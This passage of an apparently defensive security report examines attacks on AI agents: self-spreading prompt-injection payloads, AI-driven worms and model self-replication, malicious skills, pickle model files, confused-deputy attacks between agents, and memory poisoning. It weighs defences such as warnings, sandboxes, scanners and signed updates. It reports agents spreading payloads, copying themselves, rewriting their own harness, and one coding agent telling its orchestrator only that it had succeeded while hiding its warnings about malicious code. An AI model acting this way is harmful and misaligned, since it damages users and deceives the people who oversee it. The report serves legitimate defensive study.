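The researchers then bred payloads that carried a specific action. One created a file advertising a cryptocurrency, one secretly altered a programmer's saved work, one deleted the user's files, and one ran an installation script from an unknown source. All four spread on both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, because they presented the actions as useful or routine. A payload that stole secrets never spread on Claude Haiku 4.5 and had only some success on Gemini 3 Flash. After a small drop at the second hop, infection rates stayed roughly level along the chain.

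Many of the bred payloads also dwelt on memory loss, consciousness and persistence, and some used mystical talk of echoes and resonance. Themes of consciousness or persistence appeared in 99% of the most successful payloads, but also in 96% of those that Kimi K2.5 wrote without breeding, so the themes came mostly from the model that wrote the payloads. Removing them made harmful payloads spread less well on average, but some payloads without them still spread well. A filter for this style would catch many of these payloads but miss one that an attacker had written plainly.

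### Where the payload is stored

For the four action payloads, the researchers recorded where each infected agent had stored the text and what happened at its next meeting.

| Where the agent had stored the payload | Share of attempts | New agent infected | Failed because of the sender | Failed because of the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the file loaded into its system prompt | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
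| In other files | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

The difference comes almost entirely from the senders. When the payload was in another file, the sending agent often ran without reading it, or read it but didn't treat it as a reason to act. Receivers refused somewhat less often in those cases.

This suggests that making the standing file read-only to the agent would be a simple defence. If every infected agent had to use other files, the success rate might fall from about 50% to 17%. However, the researchers bred these payloads while the standing file was writable. An attacker who knew it was read-only could look for a better way to use the remaining files.

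### When an infection grows

The figures in the table give the average chance p that a meeting with an infected agent infects a clean one:

p = 0.88 × 0.55 + 0.12 × 0.17 ≈ 0.50

If each infected agent meets c clean agents, it infects 0.50c of them on average. The infection grows when 0.50c is greater than 1, which means when each infected agent meets more than two clean ones. The table compares three meetings per agent at this 50% rate with three at a rate of 10%.

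| | p = 0.50 | p = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average new infections per infected agent | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Expected new infections in the fifth generation | 7.6 | 0.002 |
| Expected new infections in the tenth generation | 58 | Almost none |
| Expected total after ten generations, with the first agent | 171 | 1.4 |
| Chance that the infection dies out by itself | 24% | 100% |

At p = 0.50, the infection still dies out about a quarter of the time, because the first few agents may happen to infect nobody. At p = 0.10, it usually ends with the first agent. With three meetings per agent, even an imperfect defence will stop the growth if it pushes p below one in three.

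The model assumes that every meeting is with a clean agent, that meetings are independent, that p stays the same along the chain, and that nobody cleans up infected agents. Real networks run out of clean agents, so growth slows. Copies of one model also break the assumption of independence, and a single average can hide the fact that one group of agents is immune and another is defenceless.

How far an infection spreads also depends on which agents can message each other and where it starts. Suppose each of the 85 migration agents can message only its parent and its children, and an infected agent gets one chance to infect each of them, with probability p = 0.50. An infection that starts at the bottom of the tree then reaches about 4 other agents on average, because it has to move up the tree before it can spread to other branches. One that starts at the top reaches 14 on average. If every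 agent could message every other, the first infected agent would directly infect 42 on average.

Zhang and colleagues made a similar projection for 40,000 OpenClaw agents. They assumed that each agent has five contacts per cycle and that operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle. Even with Kimi-K2.5, the share of infected agents would level off at about 95%. If operators cleaned half of the infected agents each cycle, 37% to 58% of all agents would still be infected, depending on the model, because cleaned agents can catch the worm again.

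The projection partly understates the danger because it uses the rate at which AgentWorm completed all its steps, including the harmful action, although the worm can spread without that action. Kimi-K2.5 passed on the payload in 55% of trials but completed every step in only 40%. The larger uncertainty is that the projection may overstate the danger. The five contacts are an assumption, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that other traffic and watchful humans would lower the success rate on real networks.

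### What makes agents resist

Models differed as much in the chains as in the coding project, but in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even when the researchers put a payload in its own standing file, it removed the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, though less so when its standing file was empty. GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

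Both GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had rejected AI dominance in the coding project. So a model that rejects an openly harmful idea may still spread a harmful action if the payload makes it look like housekeeping. The results also show that a more capable model isn't necessarily more resistant.

Agents with an empty standing file were easier to infect than those with OpenClaw's default text. Agents with coding tasks spread the payloads less, mostly because an infected agent focused on its project and failed to pass the payload on. Every agent in the migration has work to do, so p = 0.50 is probably too high there. This is weak protection, though, because an attacker might find a payload that fits into the work.

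### Warnings as a defence

The most effective defense in *Mind Viruses* was one paragraph in the standing file that described self-spreading ideas and told the agent to refuse any request to do something and pass the request on. With this paragraph, none of the action payloads spread. Some of the warned agents persuaded the infected one to clean its own file.

The researchers then tried to evolve payloads that could get past the warning. They tested more than 150 payloads over 15 generations on Claude Haiku 4.5, and gave the model that rewrote the payloads full records of its failures. No payload spread further than one hop, and the best one made that hop about 5% of the time. At p = 0.05, an infection could grow only with more than 20 contacts per agent.

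Warnings did much worse against AgentWorm. Zhang and colleagues tested three sets of instructions taken from OpenClaw users, ranging from general caution to an explicit ban on changing configuration files at a stranger's request. Averaged over four models, the attack's success rate fell from 65% to 55% with the weakest set and to 37% with the strongest. Attacks that used malicious skills still succeeded half the time against the strongest set.

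The gap may come partly from what the warnings describe. The warning paragraph in *Mind Viruses* describes the request to pass the payload on, which self-spreading payloads can hardly do without. The warnings that Zhang and colleagues tested concern untrusted instructions and file changes, which are harder to tell apart from normal work. The two teams also used mostly different models, and AgentWorm could make several attempts and arrive inside a skill. Neither team tested its warnings on the other's payloads, so nobody knows how much each difference matters.

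A warning takes little effort to add, so it makes sense to include one. But it works only if the model resists the attacker's instructions every time, while a limit outside the model doesn't depend on the model's judgment. When Zhang and colleagues turned on OpenClaw's sandbox, the agent's changes to its rules disappeared at the end of each session, and AgentWorm's success rate fell to zero. This is expected, because a payload can't persist in a file that the agent can't permanently change. But the researchers checked for spread in a fresh conversation, so the test may have missed an agent that forwarded the payload immediately. The sandbox also prevents the agent from keeping useful changes to its own rules.

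Few people seem to use this protection. Zhang and colleagues found 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files on GitHub, and none enabled the sandbox. People who publish their settings may not be typical, but the result is hard to dismiss.

### Failure on a social network

Papadopoulos and colleagues built a replica of Moltbook, a social network for agents that had tens of thousands of active agents at its peak. Infected agents had to spread their payloads through public posts, and the same breeding method failed to produce a payload that kept spreading. This result is surprising if an infection needs many contacts, because a social network should provide them.

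The researchers attribute this to agents being more suspicious of posts than of direct messages, and to the payload having to compete with unrelated posts. Some payloads infected a first agent, but its reposts were too diluted to infect others. In terms of the threshold, the network had a large c but a tiny p.

One version did spread moderately well on Gemini 3 Flash. It persuaded the agent to run an installation script, which overwrote the agent's standing file with the full payload. Because ordinary code copied the payload, paraphrase and dilution no longer mattered. A harness that stopped agents from running unknown scripts would block this version, although similar limits on commands didn't stop AgentWorm from spreading.

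The real Moltbook shows a similar pattern. The researchers searched posts up to March 2026 and found about 2,000, from about 400 accounts, that tried to start something like a mind virus. In most cases, a few accounts wrote nearly all of the later posts. One campaign asked agents to post in a particular forum and repeat the invitation. Seven accounts drove it by posting at regular intervals, and everyone else stopped posting soon after those seven did. A few agents followed the instruction, but there was no sign that they infected others.

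The closest thing to an exception was a mock religion called Crustafarianism, which lasted a little longer after its main promoter slowed down. It was also popular with people, who may have spread some of it themselves. The search began with a list of keywords, so it could have missed a subtle payload, though it would probably have caught an explosive outbreak.

Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that mind viruses are a real but currently limited threat. They point out that an attacker often doesn't need one. If several agents share a machine, compromising one agent may be enough to control the machine, and flooding an open social network with posts is easier than spreading a virus through it. A self-spreading payload is more useful when outsiders can't contact the target directly, as with an agent deep inside a company.

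### Worms that carry their own model

The attacks described so far depend on the victim's own model following the payload's instructions. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a different kind of worm, which carries its own program and model and uses them to break into ordinary computers.

A traditional worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so patching the flaws they exploit stops it. Guan and colleagues' worm examines each machine for weaknesses and writes an attack to exploit what it finds. It uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and the model is small enough to run on a single graphics processor. When the worm captures a machine with a suitable processor, it installs a copy of the model there. On weaker machines, such as printers and cameras, it installs only its program, which sends requests to a captured machine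 that has the model. Because the model runs on captured machines, the attacker pays nothing for the computing power, and no AI company can cut off the worm's access to the model.

Guan and colleagues ran the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines, for seven days each time. On average, it took control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, reaching as many as seven generations. They describe the 23.1 machines as 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 is 70% of 33. The higher figure matches 23.1 divided by 31.3, the average number of weaknesses the worm identified.

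The team had given the machines common, real-world weaknesses, so a well-maintained network should resist the worm better. More worryingly, the worm used published warnings to exploit three flaws that became public after its model's training had ended. Companies that take weeks to install a security update may therefore be too slow to prevent such attacks.

The two kinds of worm need different defences. A warning in an agent's instructions is useless against Guan and colleagues' worm because the attacker chooses the instructions. The company has to rely on fast updates, strong passwords and barriers between parts of its network. Those measures do little against a payload like AgentWorm's, which uses channels and permissions that the company has approved. An attacker could also combine the two worms, using a text that persuades an agent to install the program.

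In May 2026, Palisade Research reported that its agents had broken into a vulnerable web application, stolen credentials, and started a copy of a model and its harness on a new machine. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in up to 81% of attempts to copy a version of Qwen. A much smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, reached 33%.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes a report of 12 October 2026 in which Anthropic's Frontier Red Team examined whether such a worm could run on cheap household devices. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, set up the software for running a model on eight of nine types of hardware. In another test, 15 Android television boxes costing about $55 each ran a larger model together, but produced only 0.39 tokens per second.

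The team also tested copying across eight simulated Android devices with a deliberately open connection. A very large model, GLM-5.2, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. It ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, because the devices couldn't have held GLM-5.2 itself. None of the other open-weight models completed the process without GLM-5.2's help. The experiments therefore don't show that a model small enough for these devices can copy itself from one to the next.

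Anthropic projects that models with around 30 billion parameters could do this by the end of 2026. That projection relies on past trends in general ability, which may not predict this skill. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026), an AFP report, quotes Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois, who found the results unsurprising but cautioned that nobody had independently verified them.

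Such a worm would also be slow. Anthropic estimates that a small model running on television boxes would need at least 28 hours to set itself up on a new device. Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices at that speed would take about 6,300 years of work, but the copies would do that work in parallel. If each copy produced another every 28 hours and never failed, the number of copies would double every 28 hours and pass two million in about 25 days. Repeated failures, shortages of vulnerable devices and the heavy network traffic from copying models would slow the worm down. Anthropic didn't test it against real security controls.

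## Sharing code, skills and model files, and installing updates

The worm that Guan and colleagues built exploited flaws that had only recently become public, so companies need to update their agents quickly. But an attacker who controls the update channel can change every agent that uses it without having to persuade any of them. Skill registries and model-sharing sites carry a similar risk.

In the migration, a peer might offer the company's agents a conversion script, a skill that explains the new library, or a set of adapter weights, each of which can do harm in a different way.

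| Shared file | What it can do on arrival | What an inspection can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Executable code | Nothing until a program or agent runs it, then anything that the running process may do | Code that it downloads later |
| Skill | Enter the agent's context and direct its tools | A harmful instruction in ordinary English |
| Model file | Run code while it loads, in some formats, then influence every answer | How the weights behave on inputs that nobody tested |

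### Why skills need separate treatment

A skill is usually a folder containing a file of written instructions, SKILL.md, and sometimes scripts and reference documents. The agent first sees a short description, then loads the full instructions into its context if it judges the skill useful for its task. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, points out that a malicious skill can then act through the agent's logged-in sessions, so an attacker doesn't need to exploit a software flaw.

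*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill for summarising spreadsheets whose last step tells the agent to upload the spreadsheet to an outside address for "validation". The skill needs no script to do this, so a scanner that looks for malicious code would find nothing.

Most real attacks mix text and code. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found 632 security problems in 157 skills they judged malicious, and 84% of them were in SKILL.md. That figure somewhat overstates how much the attacks relied on persuading the agent, because only 209 of the 632 problems were attacks on its instructions or behaviour. Most of the problems in SKILL.md must therefore have been of other kinds, such as commands to download and run a program. A scanner could recognise some of these commands if it read the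 documentation as well as the scripts.

### The audits of ClawHub

ClawHub, OpenClaw's public skill registry, started without signatures or automated scanning, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills. In early February 2026, the security company Koi (2026) examined all 2,857 skills in the registry and found 341 malicious ones. It attributed 335 of them to a single campaign it named ClawHavoc.

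The ClawHavoc skills had professional-looking documentation with instructions to first install a program that stole passwords and other private data. On Windows, the program came in a password-protected archive, which automated scanners couldn't open. Twenty-eight of the skills were disguised as tools for keeping software up to date. By 16 February, ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills and Koi's count had risen to 824, including fake security scanners.

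At about the same time, the security company Snyk scanned 3,984 skills from ClawHub. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026, *Technical Report*) confirmed by hand that 76 were malicious, but didn't have time to review everything the scan had flagged. All 76 contained malicious code, and 91% also used prompt injection, which could persuade the agent to accept code that a person would reject. Eight of the 76 were still available when Snyk published.

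Other studies covered more of the ecosystem. Liu and colleagues studied two registries that index skills from public code repositories. *MalSkills* (2026) describes a scan of skills from seven registries. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) gives ClawHub's own verdicts on the skills it listed on 31 May.

| Study | Skills examined | Malicious skills | Basis of the count |
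|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 2,857 | 341 (11.9%) | A researcher checked every finding |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | At least 76 (1.9%) | Manual review of some flagged skills |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | 157 (0.16%) | Tests in a sandbox, then manual review |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 | 400 (0.27%) | Manual review of 620 flagged skills |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | 206 (0.31%) | Automated verdicts |

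The May snapshot leaves out skills that ClawHub had already removed, and the studies defined "malicious" differently, so these figures don't show that ClawHub became forty times safer between February and May. When Yang and colleagues rechecked Liu and colleagues' 157 skills, they confirmed only 95 as deliberate attacks, although the registries had removed all 157. *SoK* reports that 36.8% of ClawHub skills were malicious, but this seems to be a misreading of Snyk's figure for skills with security issues, many of which were not malicious.

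However, Unit 42 found that ClawHavoc's server was still supplying malware to new skills more than three months after its exposure. Users give each other little warning. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that 78% of ClawHub's skills had neither a star nor a comment.

### How well scanners work

ClawHub now checks each new version of a skill before publishing it. OpenClaw runs three scanners, then gives their results to an OpenAI agent, which classifies the skill as clean, suspicious or malicious. One scanner looks for known patterns in code and text, another checks files with antivirus software, and the third assesses the skill's instructions and the powers it requests.

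The three scanners rarely agree. Koc and colleagues found that 82% of the flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner. Some disagreement makes sense, because the scanners look for different things. Of the 206 skills that an agent judged malicious, the antivirus scanner flagged 150 and the scanner that assesses instructions flagged 14. But the agent had seen the scanners' results, so the comparison doesn't show which scanner is more accurate.

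Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills. ClawHub's own pattern-based scanner blocked no benign skills but caught only 7.4% of the malicious ones. Skill-vetter, a skill that guides an agent through a security review, performed best overall. With the Qwen3.6 model, it caught 93% of malicious skills and blocked 6.3% of benign ones.

Using a language model helped most clearly on a set of attacks written mostly in plain language. One scanner caught 7.5% of them without a model and 96.8% with Qwen3.6, while another went from 11.8% to 64.5%.

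Even a 6.3% false-positive rate is a serious problem when malicious skills are rare. Suppose a registry of 67,453 skills contains 206 malicious ones, as ClawHub's verdicts suggest. A scanner with skill-vetter's error rates would catch about 192 of these and miss 14, but it would also block about 4,240 benign skills, so only one in 23 blocked skills would be malicious. Scanning the whole registry would cost only about $80 in model fees, based on Yang and colleagues' per-skill estimate, but people would need a lot of time to check the results.

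Many of the errors came from misjudging context. One scanner blocked a phone-call skill for sending its access key to the service that had issued it, which is how logging in normally works. In 151 of its 177 misses across three models, skill-vetter detected the malicious behaviour but dismissed it as harmless. An attacker can probably encourage such mistakes, because the reviewing model has to read the attacker's explanation of why the skill needs to do something suspicious.

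A company could reduce the risk by keeping a small store of approved skills that its agents can't change. A scanner can help choose the skills, but a person should read each one and check whether its task needs the access it requests.

### Model files that run code

Some model file formats let a file run code when it is loaded. The best-known is pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can make the loader import a function by name and call it with values from the file. This is useful for rebuilding complicated objects, but an attacker can name a function that runs a system command. The command then runs during loading, before the model receives any input.

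PyTorch, a popular library for building models, traditionally saved weights with pickle. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, its loader has accepted only a restricted set of objects and functions by default. Earlier versions offered this restriction as an option, but a flaw in it still let a malicious file run code.

Hugging Face's safetensors format avoids the problem by storing no instructions to run, so an attacker can't use the format itself to call a function. The file starts with a header that lists each block of numbers by name, type, shape and position. The numbers follow, and the loader only has to read them into memory. A bug in the loader could still be dangerous.

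Safetensors doesn't make the weights safe to use. The format only controls how software stores and reads the numbers, so a valid safetensors file can contain a model with a backdoor. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who upload adapters with backdoors to sharing sites and wait for others to merge them.

A model download may include files besides the weights, such as Python code or a template that formats conversations before the model reads them. An attacker could use the template to add an instruction to every input. A company that accepts weights only as safetensors files therefore still needs to check the other files.

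### Signing a whole folder

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) can sign all these files together. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, developed it for models. The signing tool computes a hash of each file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest with the publisher's private key. The recipient's tool recomputes the hashes and checks the signature. By default, the check fails if someone has changed, removed or added a file.

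NVIDIA uses OMS for models in its catalogue and has extended it to skills. OMS suits skills because, as NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* explains, a reviewer needs to consider the whole folder. If only the scripts were signed, an attacker could change SKILL.md without invalidating the signature.

As with Agent Cards, a valid signature doesn't show that the signer is honest. The attackers behind ClawHavoc could have signed their own skills. ClawHub could instead sign each skill after reviewing it, so that users can check that they received the version it reviewed. Koc and colleagues describe this as a proposal that ClawHub hadn't implemented as of mid-2026. The signature's value would also depend on how good the review was.

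The recipient also can't tell from an OMS signature whether a newer version exists. An attacker could therefore supply an old version with a known flaw, and its signature would still be valid.

### A secure update, step by step

Some skills update themselves with no protection. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe one from Moltbook, the social network for agents, which told agents to check the site regularly and replace their copy of the skill whenever a new version appeared. Anyone who controlled the site could have given new instructions to every agent that did this. A review of the original skill couldn't have shown what the site would send later.

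The Update Framework (TUF), which grew out of academic research published in 2010, is a better model. It uses four kinds of signed metadata, which are files that describe the update:

| Metadata | What it contains | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys for each kind of metadata and the number of signatures required | Establishes whom to trust |
| Timestamp | The current snapshot's version | Shows that the information is recent |
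| Snapshot | The current version of each list of files | Stops an attacker from combining old and new lists |
| Targets | The length and hash of each file | Identifies the approved files |

Suppose the company wants to install a new version of the harness for all 85 agents. The updater, a separate program that the agents can't change, would do the following:

1. It starts with a root file that the company installed in advance. If there is a new root file, the updater accepts it only with enough signatures from both the old and the new sets of keys.
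2. It downloads the timestamp file and checks its signature and expiry date. If the file expires after a day, an attacker who blocks the connection can hide a new version for no more than about a day before the updater notices.
3. It checks the snapshot and the targets file in the same way and rejects any metadata with a lower version number than it has already accepted. This stops a rollback attack, in which the attacker offers an old release with a known flaw.
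4. It checks that enough approvers have signed the targets file.
5. It downloads the new harness, compares its length and hash with those in the targets file, and installs it only if they match.

The timestamp key has to be kept online because it signs new files often. An attacker who steals only that key can delay updates for a while but can't approve a malicious harness. The company can keep the more powerful root and targets keys offline.

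The version check is weaker for short-lived agents. If each child starts from a saved image and runs its own updater, the updater can compare a new release only with the versions recorded in that image. An attacker could then get the child to accept any version released since the image was made, including those the company has withdrawn. It would be safer for the machine that launches the children to record the highest version number and install the update before they start.

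TUF leaves the pace of a release up to the company, which could start with a few agents on low-risk work, check their results, and then expand to the rest. If a faulty update has an independent 10% chance of causing a visible problem in each agent, a trial with four agents has a 34% chance of revealing it, and a trial with 16 has an 81% chance. These figures are too high for copies doing similar work, because such copies tend to fail together. A malicious update can also behave normally during the trial and cause harm later.

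The company also needs a way to return to the previous version. TUF's updater would reject the old metadata, so the company would publish new metadata that has a higher version number and lists the old harness file. It should test this rollback before releasing the update, because the new harness may save memory files in a format that the old one can't read.

### What a three-of-five rule withstands

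TUF lets the company require several signatures on one file. If the file needs signatures from three of five keys, an attacker who steals two keys can't approve an update, and the company can lose any two keys and still release updates.

If each signer has an independent probability q of being compromised, the probability that an attacker controls at least three is

10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵

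The three terms give the chances of exactly three, four and five compromised signers.

| Chance that a given signer is compromised | Three of five, independent signers | Three of five, identical copies that fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.001% | 1% |
| 5% | 0.12% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.86% | 10% |

If the signers are five copies of one agent, a prompt injection that works on one may work on all of them, so in the worst case the rule gives no more protection than a single signature. The attacker doesn't need to steal any keys, because an injection hidden in the proposed code can get each copy to approve it. TUF can't check that the signers decide independently, only that their signatures come from different keys.

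A mixed group of signers is safer than a group of identical copies. Suppose two of five signers are copies that always fail together, the other three are people who fail independently, and each signer has a 5% chance of compromise. An attacker then has about a 0.7% chance of getting three signatures, which is six times the chance with five independent signers but one-seventh of the chance with five identical copies. In general, the number of signers who share a weakness should be smaller than the number of signatures required.

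People can share weaknesses too. If three employees hold separate keys but all approve whatever an agent's summary recommends, their approvals depend on the same summary.

### Agents that rewrite their own harness

An agent can often change the files that shape its later behaviour, and sometimes the harness itself. If the top migration agent notices that its harness keeps rereading the same files, it might write a fix. This could be useful, but the same access would let a compromised agent remove a permission check.

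Attackers already use self-modification. *MalSkillBench* (2026) describes a skill that adds itself to the actions a harness performs automatically at certain points. After one use, every later session downloads and runs the attacker's code, even if the user never calls the skill again. Another skill, advertised as an agent that "expands, adapts, and evolves", includes a script that rewrites the agent's own prompt. *SoK* also warns of a potential risk with agents that write their own skills, which could use a malicious skill as a template and copy the attack into new ones.

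If an agent signs its own fix, the signature proves that someone with access to the agent's key signed the code and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't prove that the code is safe or that anyone else has read it. The signature is still useful as a record of who proposed the change, but approval should require a key that the agent can't use.

The amount of review should depend on what the change can affect:

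| Proposed change | Reasonable approval |
|---|---|
| The agent's notes for its current task | None, if the harness deletes them afterwards |
| A skill or standing instructions | A reviewer outside the agent's part of the tree, before any agent loads the new version |
| Harness code | Tests that the agent can't change, and at least one person who reads the code |
| Permissions, signing keys or the approval process | Several people |

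TUF can enforce part of this division because the main signers can delegate authority to sign particular files to other keys. The company could accept signatures from a skill reviewer's key on files in the skills folder but not on a new harness.

The agent should write its proposed change to a separate copy of the code, never to the running version. After reviewers approve the change, a machine that the agent doesn't control should build the harness from the source they read. Otherwise, the agent could show them a harmless change and supply a different program for release.

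The updater, the root file and the tests also have to stay outside the agent's control. If the agent can edit any of them, its first change could let its second go through without approval.

Human review will be hard to sustain if agents propose changes faster than people can read them. If each of the 85 agents proposed one change a day and each review took 20 minutes, reviewers would need about 28 hours of work a day. The company could let agents add suggested improvements to a shared list and have people choose a few to develop. This would slow the agents' self-improvement, but approving 85 changes a day without reading them would provide almost no protection.

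## What a parent takes back from a child: reports and memories

A company may require several people to approve a change to the harness, yet let a child's report into its parent's context without review. The parent's model reads the report and uses it to choose the next action. Since the parent often has wider permissions than the child, text in the report may lead the parent to run a command that the child could not run itself.

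### The confused deputy

In the migration, an agent at the bottom of the tree might be able to read web pages and edit one folder but not install software. It reads a bug report that contains a prompt injection, then tells its parent that the tests will pass once someone installs a certain package. The parent has permission to install packages, so it installs this one.

Neither agent has exceeded its permissions. The child wrote a report, and the parent used a power it was supposed to have. This is the confused deputy problem, named in a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, with the parent as the deputy. It can also arise between peers. Narrowing the child's credentials doesn't help, because the installation uses the parent's. A self-copying payload could repeat the attack at each level of the tree.

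*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tested this on three open-source frameworks (AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT). In a typical setup, an orchestrator (an agent that assigns work to others) directs agents that read files, browse the web or run code. The user makes a harmless request, such as asking what a web page says. The attacker has made the page look like a fake error message saying that the content can be read only by running a program. The browsing agent reports the error, and the orchestrator tells the code-running agent to run the attacker's program.

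The study tested four models from 2024 and ran each version of the attack ten times. It reports that a malicious web page succeeded on average 45% to 64% of the time, depending on the setup. These averages don't match the results for each model. For example, one setup has a reported average of 58%, although none of its four models scored below 60%. Simple averages of the results for each model range from 49% to 77%. Standard prompt injections worked at most 1% of the time.

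GPT-4o never ran malicious code when the user asked for it directly, but systems built on GPT-4o ran it in 58% to 90% of trials of the web-page attack. Checking each model separately would again miss the danger. Reports can also leave out warnings. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and wrote warnings next to the code, but told the orchestrator only that it had succeeded. The orchestrator then ordered the coding agent to run the code.

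### Do models obey other agents more readily?

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, studied what happens when one agent asks another to run something. They tried three ways of getting 18 models to install malware.

| How the command arrived | Models that ran the malware at least once |
|---|---|
| Directly, in the user's prompt | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| In hidden text in a document that the agent retrieved | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
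| From another agent, which had retrieved the document | 18 of 18 (100%) |

Each model faced six versions of each attack, with up to three tries per version, and a single success counted as a failure of the model. The percentages are therefore shares of models, not the chance that an attack works.

The paper's main claim is that models will obey a command from a peer even if they refuse it from a person or a document. This claim rests on few models, since only Llama 4 resisted the command from a person, and only Llama 4, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted it from a document.

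The attacks also differed in more than the sender. In the direct and document attacks, the command came with urgent, manipulative language that may have alerted the models. In the peer attack, the first agent passed on only the command, to a second agent whose only job was to carry out instructions. The experiment shows that dividing up the work can remove the warning signs, but not that models trust other agents more than people.

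Giving the second agent a narrower tool sometimes stopped the peer attack. When the tool could only check the connection to a network address, all three models tested extracted the address and ignored the rest of the command. But when the tool was a file-search program that could also start other programs, the attack worked on all three.

### Evidence from 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated either experiment on 2026 models, but related tests suggest that parents still give some reports too much weight. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested 16 combinations of model and harness in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*. Each orchestrator had four children, and one child's instructions led it to give risky advice. When another child's report contradicted that advice, the orchestrator still acted on the advice 72% of the time, on average across the 16 systems. The rate was 48.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol in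 the OpenCode harness and 100% for Kimi K2.6. But the benchmark recorded this failure in only 760 of its 27,826 valid runs, so the rates for individual systems may rest on few cases.

The researchers also swapped the labels that identified each child's model family to the orchestrator. This nearly tripled how often the orchestrator obtained the risky response, although the models themselves stayed the same. Of the three defences they tried, hiding the labels helped most consistently.

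A parent can also become careless about checking a child with a good record. In *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), the four most capable of six models largely stopped checking a partner that had been reliable in earlier games. An attacker could exploit this by letting a child send accurate reports until its parent stops checking them.

Using cheaper models for child agents adds another risk. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) describes a test of Claude Code in which Opus 5 could handle a task safely by itself but failed when it had to delegate to Haiku 4.5. If the company runs the 64 bottom agents on a weaker model to save money, it may also make the top agent less safe.

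The harness can give a bad report more authority as the report moves through the tree. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), text that an agent reads in a code repository starts as tool output, which has low authority. If the agent delegates that text as a task, the harness presents it to the child as a message from the user. An injection could gain authority in the same way when a parent reads one child's report and assigns the suggested fix to another child.

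### How memories merge

A report matters mainly while the parent's session lasts, but a memory can affect every later session. Each child in the migration returns memories worth keeping, and the parent or its harness has to combine them. (A parent can also learn from reports by training on them, which changes its weights instead of its files.)

The simplest method is to append each of the child's memories to the parent's file. This keeps the wording, and the harness can record the child's name and sources beside each memory. But the file grows, and memories that contradict each other accumulate.

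Summarising keeps the file short, but it tends to remove the source of a statement. Suppose a child writes, "A forum post says the tests don't need the signature check." Its parent shortens this to "The tests don't need the signature check." The next agent up can no longer tell that the claim came from a stranger. By the time a statement from the bottom reaches the top, three agents have reworded it.

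Agents can instead save memories in a shared store and search it as needed. One child's entry can then reach any agent that searches for a related topic, even in a distant branch of the tree. The search can show where a statement came from only if the entry includes its source.

With all three methods, a statement's origin disappears when an agent writes the statement as its own, before any other agent reads it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) gives an example in which a web page tells an agent to remember that the user prefers to skip two-factor authentication, the second check at login. The agent saves this as the user's preference, and later sessions skip the check. This false origin is worse than a missing one because agents are supposed to respect their users' preferences.

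### Planted memories in Claude Code and Codex

Memory poisoning works only if an attacker gets text into an agent's memory file and a later session acts on it. In *Bad Memory* (July 2026), Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues mainly studied the second step. They tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in the workspace of a fictional software engineer. The researchers planted one of three instructions in the workspace's files, gave the agent an ordinary task, and counted how often it did what the attacker wanted.

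| Model | Add code that prints the user's private key | Install a package with known security flaws | Recommend a particular credit card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

Each figure comes from only ten trials. When the researchers repeated the private-key test on Haiku 4.5 as the start of a longer experiment, the rate was 60% instead of 80%. GPT-5.2's zero for the package is misleading because the model accepted the instruction but told the user to do the installation. In one case, it copied the instruction into the file that Codex loads at the start of every session.

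A model that refuses to follow an instruction may still leave it in a file for the next session. In ten sequences of three sessions each, Opus 4.7 never added the code that printed the key, but the instruction was still in the file at the end of every sequence. The two Codex models usually deleted it. With Haiku 4.5, the attack's success rate rose from 60% in the first session to 100% in the last. The researchers attribute this rise to code from the first session, which made the instruction look like normal practice. Any child that inherits such a file also receives the instruction, as Cai and colleagues showed for OpenClaw.

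Gadgil and colleagues also say that outside content rarely made an agent overwrite its own memory files. This finding is weaker because it comes from preliminary attempts for which they give no figures.

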